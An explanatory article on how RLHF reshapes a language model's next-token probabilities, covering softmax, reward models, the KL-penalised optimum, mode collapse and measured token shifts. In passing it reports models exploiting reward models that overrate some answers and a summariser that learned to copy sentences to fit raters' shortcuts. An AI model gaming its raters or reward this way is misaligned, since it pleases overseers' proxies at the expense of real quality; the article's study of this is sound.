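# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a language model's probabilities, the knowledge it shows, and the case for saying it has beliefs

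## What is a next-token probability, and where does human feedback come in?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token, or small piece of text, that could come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of existing writing so that its probabilities match how writing tends to continue. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training shifts its probabilities towards the kind of answer they preferred. Most chat assistants have gone through some version of RLHF, which makes it harder to say what their probabilities mean and whether an assistant that states a fact knows or believes it.

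### From scores to an answer

A language model processes the prompt "The capital of Australia is" as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that picks out chunks of text by how often they occur. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words.

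The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The table shows invented scores for a toy vocabulary of four tokens, with "Canberra" as a single token for simplicity.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| a | 2 | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% |

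A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that everything adds up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets when running the model. At $T = 1$, a token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as probable. Halving the temperature doubles every gap in $s_i/T$, so the same one-point difference makes the token 7.4 times as probable. When $T$ is near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank and involves no training.

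In the third row, the 8.7% on "a" reflects a different way of phrasing the sentence, which could continue "The capital of Australia is a planned city in the south-east". It is therefore no sign of doubt about which city is the capital. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested factual recall in base models (models trained only to predict existing text) because fine-tuning can also move probability onto tokens that have nothing to do with the answer.

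To write an answer, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. With the toy numbers at temperature 1, the model would produce "Sydney" in roughly one run out of four, so a single answer is weak evidence about the distribution behind it. Real distributions can be much more lopsided. The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* includes an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, gives the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland, which is 1,611 metres. After "1" and the comma, the model put 99.3% on "611" and 0.7% on "622".

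That height takes three tokens, and the probability of the whole is the product of the three steps. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the general rule as

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

where $\rho$ is the language model and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Products of this kind shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability below one in a billion, however true it is. Two consequences follow. Researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and nobody can read the probability of a particular wording as the model's confidence in the fact it expresses, because the same fact has thousands of wordings that share the probability among them.

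### What pretraining rewards

The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, uses text from the web, books, code and encyclopedias. At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. With the toy table, the loss is 0.44 if the document continues with "Canberra" and 1.44 if it continues with "Sydney". In the second case, the adjustment makes "Sydney" more probable.

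Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the principle with a coin. If 20 tosses give 17 heads, that result is most likely when the chance of heads is 17/20, or 85%. Text prediction works the same way. Suppose that 1,000 training documents contained our prompt in contexts the model couldn't tell apart, and that 760 continued with "Canberra" and 240 with "Sydney", a common mistake because Sydney is the bigger city. The loss would be lowest for a model that assigned 76% to "Canberra" and 24% to "Sydney", because it measures how well the model predicts the documents, not whether they are right about Australia. The probability of a continuation is therefore an estimate of how often text continues that way, including when the continuation is a widespread error.

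A model still has to learn many facts, indirectly, to predict text well. For example, most writing about capitals names them correctly, and the surrounding text helps to distinguish an atlas from a careless forum post. Hu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The capital of … is", filled in with countries and US states. For 42 of these places, the incorrect answer they compared with the capital was the most populous city, such as Chicago for Illinois. On average, the smallest model they tested, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, gave the most populous city a higher probability, while the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, favored the capital. Both were base models, so neither had been trained with rewards for correct answers.

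The prompt can also make a false answer more likely. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which the prompt stated a false capital, for instance that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for that country's capital. The language model Pythia-1.4b was more likely to repeat the false capital, instead of giving the one it had memorised in training, when the country appeared less often in text.

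The pull of probable text also turns up where it has no business. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a test in which models had to decode sentences written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. Each puzzle had exactly one right answer, and how ordinary the hidden sentence sounded should have made no difference. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 had already been through assistant training by then, so the later stages had not removed the habit. (These are figures for a 2023 model, and current ones are far stronger.)

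*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the resulting problem. Developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but they do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The standard remedy has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

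Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the model now learns to predict how a helpful answer continues instead of how a web page continues.

In the second step people compare answers. Writing an ideal answer is slow and picking the better of two is quick, so comparisons are a cheaper source of guidance. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. From such pairs they trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

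$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reward model gives 2.0 to "Canberra. Many people expect Sydney, which is the largest city" and 0.5 to the bare "Canberra". From the difference of 1.5, the formula predicts that people will choose the longer answer 82% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make such predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Predicting a probability makes sense because people disagree: two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed on which answer in a pair was better about 73% of the time. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them unchanged.

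If "Sydney" gets a reward of −1.0, it scores 1.5 below the bare "Canberra", which in turn scores 1.5 below the fuller answer. In this example, a difference in truth and a difference in manner therefore change the reward by the same amount. Real comparisons also mix the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a pair from a public dataset in which someone had asked who the president of South Africa was. The rejected answer was "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The label records only which answer was preferred, not whether it was preferred for being correct, careful or longer.

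The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step and needed no further human labels, because the reward model, rather than the contractors, scored the answers.

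It is an imperfect stand-in, though, and a model that chases its score without limit will find answers that the reward model overrates. The training therefore includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model. Then

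$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To compute the divergence, we draw answers from the model in training, divide each answer's probability by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If training moved the four probabilities in the table to 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, the divergence would be 0.18. Swapping the two models gives 0.26, so their order matters. In the order RLHF uses, dropping an answer that was probable under the reference model increases the divergence fairly little, while adopting one that was nearly impossible increases it a lot.

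Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times this divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, so the reward changes it less. For any given β, a single distribution is optimal, and it has a simple formula. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their writing tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges had not been asked to rate.

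Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT went through SFT and reinforcement learning. The team also mixed some ordinary pretraining text back into its training, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on some standard language tests.

### Where the method came from, and what has joined it

RLHF was first used on tasks other than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and pick the better clip. Feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions was enough to train it. The paper compares its reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

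Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2. They used 5,000 comparisons to teach it to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. The summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The contractors liked these summaries very much, possibly because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. This is an early example of a model learning to fit the shortcuts its raters take. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to all kinds of requests from OpenAI's customers.

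Since then, developers have changed both the algorithm and the source of the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues) has the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the human comparisons, and treats the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model as that answer's reward.

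Feedback can also come from another language model, which compares responses while people supply only a written list of criteria. This is called AI feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or matching a number to a known solution. RLVR suits mathematics and programming but is little help in judging whether an explanation is clear or a refusal polite, so laboratories combine the methods. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its model R1 describes reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then a round of SFT, then a final round of reinforcement learning that used automatic checks for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Allen Institute for AI built the chat versions of its OLMo 2 models with SFT, then DPO on comparisons that came largely from an AI judge, then RLVR.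 Less is public about the leading commercial systems. Barolo points out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to disclose about their training data.

The source of the reward can matter even for a question as easy as the one about Australia. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) shows answers from a very small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning with a reward that needs no human labels. Before the training, the model answered that the capital is Canberra and stopped. Afterwards, it still named Canberra but falsely added that Canberra is Australia's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. The first token that mattered was right both times, but the extra training changed what came after it. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such changes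 happen.

A difference between a 2026 chat model and its base model could come from the example answers, the human comparisons, the AI judge or the automatic checks. Only a comparison between models saved just before and just after one training stage can show what that stage did.

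## What probability distribution does RLHF aim for?

RLHF with a KL penalty aims for a reweighted version of the reference model's distribution. Training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. This factor grows more steeply when the penalty strength β is smaller, and with a small enough β, nearly all the probability can end up on a single answer.

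### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt. Training looks for the distribution π over answers $y$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. The probabilities must add up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising something under a constraint. The idea behind it is that at the best distribution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise $J$. So the gain from a little extra probability must be the same for every answer. Differentiating $J$ gives that gain:

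$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta$$

Setting this equal to one constant for all answers and solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. $J$ has a single optimum because it curves downwards in every direction.

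Suppose that a reference model has just four possible answers to the question about Australia's capital, with these invented probabilities and rewards:

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 4 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 50% | 2 | 61.0% | 80.7% | 98.9% |
| Sydney | 30% | 1 | 28.5% | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| I'm not sure | 5% | 0 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.003% |
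| Rambling | 15% | −2 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.000003% |

For β = 1, the four products are 0.50 × e² = 3.69, 0.30 × e = 0.82, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and 0.15 × e⁻² = 0.02. They add up to 4.58, and dividing each by this total gives the column. As the derivation requires, the reward minus the logarithm of the probability ratio is the same for all four answers, 1.52, which is also the value of $J$ at the optimum. The unchanged reference model would score 1.00. Always answering "Canberra" would get the top reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.31.

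The reward gap between the two cities is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula 73% of raters would pick "Canberra". With β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds, here 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.25, it multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, as a 98% majority would at β = 1. A low β therefore turns a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the model's output.

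Suppose instead that the raters don't know which city is the capital, so both answers get a reward of 2. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, and the odds stay at 5 to 3 whatever β is. With β = 1, the result is 61.8% for Canberra and 37.1% for Sydney. The false answer is now more probable than it was in the reference model, because probability has shifted from rambling and "I'm not sure" to the two confident answers. The probability of "I'm not sure" falls from 5% to 0.8%.

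### The same optimum, one token at a time

A language model produces tokens rather than whole answers, so the reweighting has to show up in its next-token probabilities. For any beginning of an answer, or prefix, $s$, let $V(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model would complete it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\middle|\; y \text{ begins with } s \,\right]$$

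At the optimum, the answers that begin with $s$ have a total probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)V(s)/Z$. Dividing the total for $s$ followed by token $t$ by the total for $s$ alone gives

$$\pi^*(t \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s)\, \frac{V(st)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose the answers are "It is Canberra", "It is Sydney", one that starts with "I'm" and one that starts with "Well", with the original rewards and β = 1. Before the first token, $V$ is 4.58, the same as $Z$. After "It", $V$ is 5.64, so the probability of "It" is multiplied by 5.64/4.58 and rises from 80% to 98.5%. The token "is" always comes next, so $V$ doesn't change and the factor is 1. After "Canberra", $V$ is 7.39, so the probability of "Canberra" rises from 62.5% to 81.9%. Multiplying 98.5% by 81.9% gives the 80.7% in the table.

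The token "It" contains no information about Australia, but it gains probability because the reference model tends to follow it with answers that raters like. The optimal probability of a next token therefore depends on the text likely to follow as well as on how raters would feel about the token itself.

Anyone who could calculate $V$ could sample from the optimum without training the model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. The number of possible completions grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so in practice $V$ has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can build up. In one of the paper's examples, the estimate is slightly too high whenever the latest token is a particular letter, and the distance between the resulting distribution and the optimum grows with the square root of the answer's length. In another,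 the estimate lags one token behind the true value, so it has no information about the token being considered, and the output distribution is the same as the reference model's.

### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Without the penalty, the best policy in our example always says "Canberra". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is a defect of the objective rather than of any particular algorithm. Average reward is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring text, so even a perfect reward and unlimited exploration would not fix the problem. The paper cites experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

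Korbak and colleagues see value in a full distribution even for factual questions and translation, though they accept that there is a case for wanting only the single best answer in these tasks. They say a full distribution makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality.

With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence by multiplying the prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then renormalising. The reference model supplies the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the likelihood. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards can't be positive. Subtracting the same number from every reward can ensure this without changing the optimum. In our example, subtracting 2 gives rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −4, and with β = 1 the likelihoods are 1, 0.37,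 0.14 and 0.02.

One could sample from the distribution in the table by drawing answers from the reference model and discarding some of them. The procedure always keeps "Canberra", keeps "Sydney" 37% of the time, "I'm not sure" 14% of the time and rambling 2% of the time, and draws again after each discarded answer. It keeps about 62% of draws, and 81% of those are "Canberra".

The evidence in this update is the raters' approval. The 81% is the share of "Canberra" among answers that pass a test of that approval, and facts about Australia affect this figure only by influencing the raters and the reference model. Since $e^{r/0.25}$ is the fourth power of $e^r$, setting β to 0.25 counts the raters' judgment four times, as though four independent groups had each reached it.

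Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for this kind of training. They point out that training for reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. I find the Bayesian reading illuminating as algebra but less useful as a guide to practice, and Korbak and colleagues list some of the gaps. It gives little help in choosing β, and it doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. It also takes the reward as given, even though raters often disagree.

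The reading distinguishes aiming for the wrong distribution from failing to reach the right one. Either failure can cause mode collapse, where a model produces the same few answers over and over.

### When the optimum itself collapses

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty lets a model keep the fluency and diversity it started with. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, start from the same formula and come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare two answers at the optimum, which makes $Z$ cancel out:

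$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

They want a distribution in which every high-reward answer has a high probability. With a weak penalty, even small differences in reward prevent this. For example, if two answers are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at the optimum. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means raters would choose the better answer 52.5% of the time.

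*Transforming and Combining Rewards* makes a similar complaint about learned rewards.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a case in which a marginal improvement to an already very good answer multiplies its odds by ten, even though the reward model probably can't reliably tell the two answers apart. The paper proposes flattening the reward above a level that counts as good, by default the 85th percentile of rewards for the base model's answers, which reduces the factor from ten to 1.01.

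The optimum can also be lopsided when rewards are exactly equal, as they normally are between correct answers in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. As with the two cities, the odds between correct answers stay the same as in the reference model, so odds of 1,000 to 1 remain 1,000 to 1 for any choice of β. Calling this "collapse" is slightly misleading, because the imbalance was already in the reference model and the optimum doesn't add to it.

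When the reward favors one answer and the reference model favors another, β determines which becomes more probable. Suppose the reference model reflected the popular misconception and gave Sydney 50% and Canberra 30%, with rewards of 1 and 2 respectively. The two answers would be equally probable at β = 1/log(5/3), or about 1.96. Canberra would be more probable below that value, and Sydney above it. A weak penalty can therefore reduce variety, but it also allows the ratings to correct a common error.

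*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee varied output, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never appear.

Researchers disagree more substantively about the direction of the KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes lost diversity to the usual direction and recommends alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when the two models are swapped in the penalty, the optimum is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-answer example with β = 1, this gives Canberra 77%, Sydney 18%, "I'm not sure" 2% and rambling 3%. Low-reward answers keep more of their probability, but answers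 with equal rewards still keep their old odds relative to each other, so the swap alone doesn't help a neglected correct answer.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the rewards so that the optimum is the distribution one wants. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

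$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so all good answers end up equally probable. The method relies on the threshold to separate good answers from bad ones, and answers below it keep their original rewards. With both cities at a reward of 2 and β = 1, Sydney's reward rises to 2.51 and each city gets a probability of 49.5%. Equal probabilities would be fine for two equally good jokes, but they make the answer about Australia's capital less accurate, because the raters' ignorance has erased the reference model's preference for the correct city.

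GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Many of the MARA runs printed both about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat requests. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 before training and 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning. MARA reached 4.1 with the usual penalty and 4.6 with the swapped one, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA did no better than ordinary training on a measure based on differences in meaning.

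### What a taste for familiar wording adds

The rewards themselves may favour whatever the reference model already finds probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this typicality bias is a basic cause of mode collapse. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

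$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

For equally useful answers, an exponent above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature, making probable answers more probable and improbable ones less so. It also makes the odds between the two cities depend on β, which they did not in the unbiased formula. With α = 0.57, the odds rise from 1.7 to 1 in the reference model to 2.2 to 1 at β = 1 and 5.3 to 1 at β = 0.25.

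The value 0.57 comes from a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

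This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the bias explains collapse. Typical answers may be clearer or better organised, which would be a good reason to find them more helpful. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 per unit of the average is only about 0.003 per unit of the total, so at β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.03 instead of 6.7. The exponent becomes large again only when β is very small, reaching about 3.9 at β = 0.001.

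*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name that needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The idea is that the most typical reply to such a request is itself a varied list. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. However, the increase may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers without probabilities. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, Llama 8B covered 94% of the possible answers with probabilities and 92% without, while GPT-4o covered 87% with them and 93% without.

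### Why training misses the optimum

The formula describes the optimum of the penalised objective, but Fan notes that practical RLHF algorithms optimise stand-ins for that objective and need not reach its optimum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical implementation, in which the program gives the reward only at the end of the answer and estimates the penalty token by token from the difference in log-probabilities between the two models.

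One obstacle to reaching the optimum is that the model learns only from answers it samples, so an excellent answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly never receive its reward. Developers also stop training early, partly to limit collapse. Stopping early tends to leave the model closer to the reference model than the optimum would be.

When β is low, a model can score almost as well as the optimum with quite different probabilities. For any distribution π, the shortfall from the best possible score is β times the KL divergence from π to the optimum. In the example of the tied cities, the optimum at low β is 62.5% Canberra and 37.5% Sydney. A model that always said "Canberra" would fall short by 0.47β. With β = 0.001, that is about 0.0005, while "Canberra" scores 4 more than rambling. The optimal odds are still 5 to 3, but departing from them lowers the score so little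 that chance variation in the sampled answers can easily matter more.

Training may even widen the gap between equally rewarded answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how probabilities change when a model follows the gradient of the average reward, the direction of steepest improvement. Each answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average reward. At the start, both cities have an advantage of 0.7, so Canberra's score rises at a rate of 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 and Sydney's at 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21. Canberra's lead grows because the model already produces it more often, and its larger share then speeds up the next step.

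Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable under this objective. That claim is too strong when there is a KL penalty, because the penalised objective is still highest at odds of 5 to 3 and pulls the model back towards them. But the pull is weak when β is small, and the feedback that favours common outcomes could explain why nearly all the ordinary runs in the experiment with 1 and 2 settled on a single number. Sinha and colleagues' fix is to divide each reward by how often that outcome appears in the current batch, which removes the advantage of being common.

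The model may also be unable to represent the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows why this matters using an example with five possible answers, three of them correct, and two imperfect candidate models. The first is correct 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. The second scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.06. A model that could represent the optimum would approach the reference model's mix of correct answers as β shrinks, but a limited model may score higher by giving up variety for a few more points of accuracy.

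More data solves only some of these problems. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that supervised fine-tuning on too few examples can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied, and that more examples bring its variety closer to that of the people it imitates. They distinguish these errors from effects of the preference objective, such as typicality bias, which persist however many comparisons developers collect.

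The same goes for systematic errors in the reward. The penalty limits how far a model can exploit them, but *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that it creates "a finite target, not a correct one". If a reward model mistakenly gave "Sydney" a 3, perhaps because raters shared the misconception and preferred answers that confirmed it, the optimum at β = 1 would be 62% Sydney and 38% Canberra. Better optimisation would only bring the model closer to those probabilities.

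## Which next-token probabilities change in practice?

In the models researchers have measured, assistant training changes the top-ranked token at about one position in five, and the base model had usually ranked the new top token second or third. This fits the token-level formula for the optimum, under which a token that already has nearly all the probability tends to keep it. However, a few changed tokens can produce a completely different answer, and it is hard to tell how many of the changes come from RLHF.

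### Scoring the tuned model's answer with the base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple method for finding these changes, called token distribution shift. First, the tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, the base model takes the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point and assigns probabilities to the next token. The researchers check where the tuned model's token ranks among those probabilities. A position is "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

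They did this for 1,000 prompts and three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each:

| Base model | Tuned model | Training in between | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-Instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

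Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open a reply politely, "Here" and "1" start a list, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" lead into a warning or a refusal. The marker that ends an answer also shifted often. By contrast, when Llama-2-7b-chat answered a question about the smallest breed of dog, most of the informative words, including "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's size, were at unshifted positions.

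The shift also shrinks as the answer goes on. The KL divergence between the two models falls, and the base model's probability for the token the tuned model chooses rises close to 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the base model already ranks that choice better than fifth on average.

Part of this agreement comes from the method. At the hundredth token, the base model is continuing 99 tokens of the tuned model's polite, well-organised answer, and a good text predictor will continue in the same way. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model generating text on its own may repeat the question or make up new ones. The 77.7% therefore measures how often the two models' predictions match when both continue the tuned model's text. It doesn't mean that the base model would have written most of the same answer by itself.

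The ranking also misses changes in confidence. If training had the same effect as halving the temperature, every token would keep its rank and the method would find no shift, even though "Canberra" in the earlier toy example would rise from 64% to 87%. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* found a change of this kind.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) examines the first token of the answer, where the prompt is the only context and no text borrowed from another model's answer can make the models' predictions more alike. Reinforcement learning steadily concentrated the probability on fewer first tokens. Training on only the high-reward part of the data produced a much more concentrated distribution than training on only the low-reward part.

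### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Sparse but Critical*, though they studied RLVR rather than RLHF. Their results show how reinforcement learning can change next-token probabilities, but they may not carry over to a reward for being helpful or polite.

The base model was Qwen2.5-32B. One version was trained with DAPO, an algorithm with no KL penalty, and another, SimpleRL, with a more tightly constrained method. The researchers had the trained models solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and compared the base and trained models' probabilities at every position in these solutions. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no token in common. Unlike a ranking, it reflects a change in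 confidence even when the top token stays the same.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. Numerals and operators were common where the divergence was low, while connecting words and terms used in reasoning were common where it was high. But the word alone didn't determine the divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

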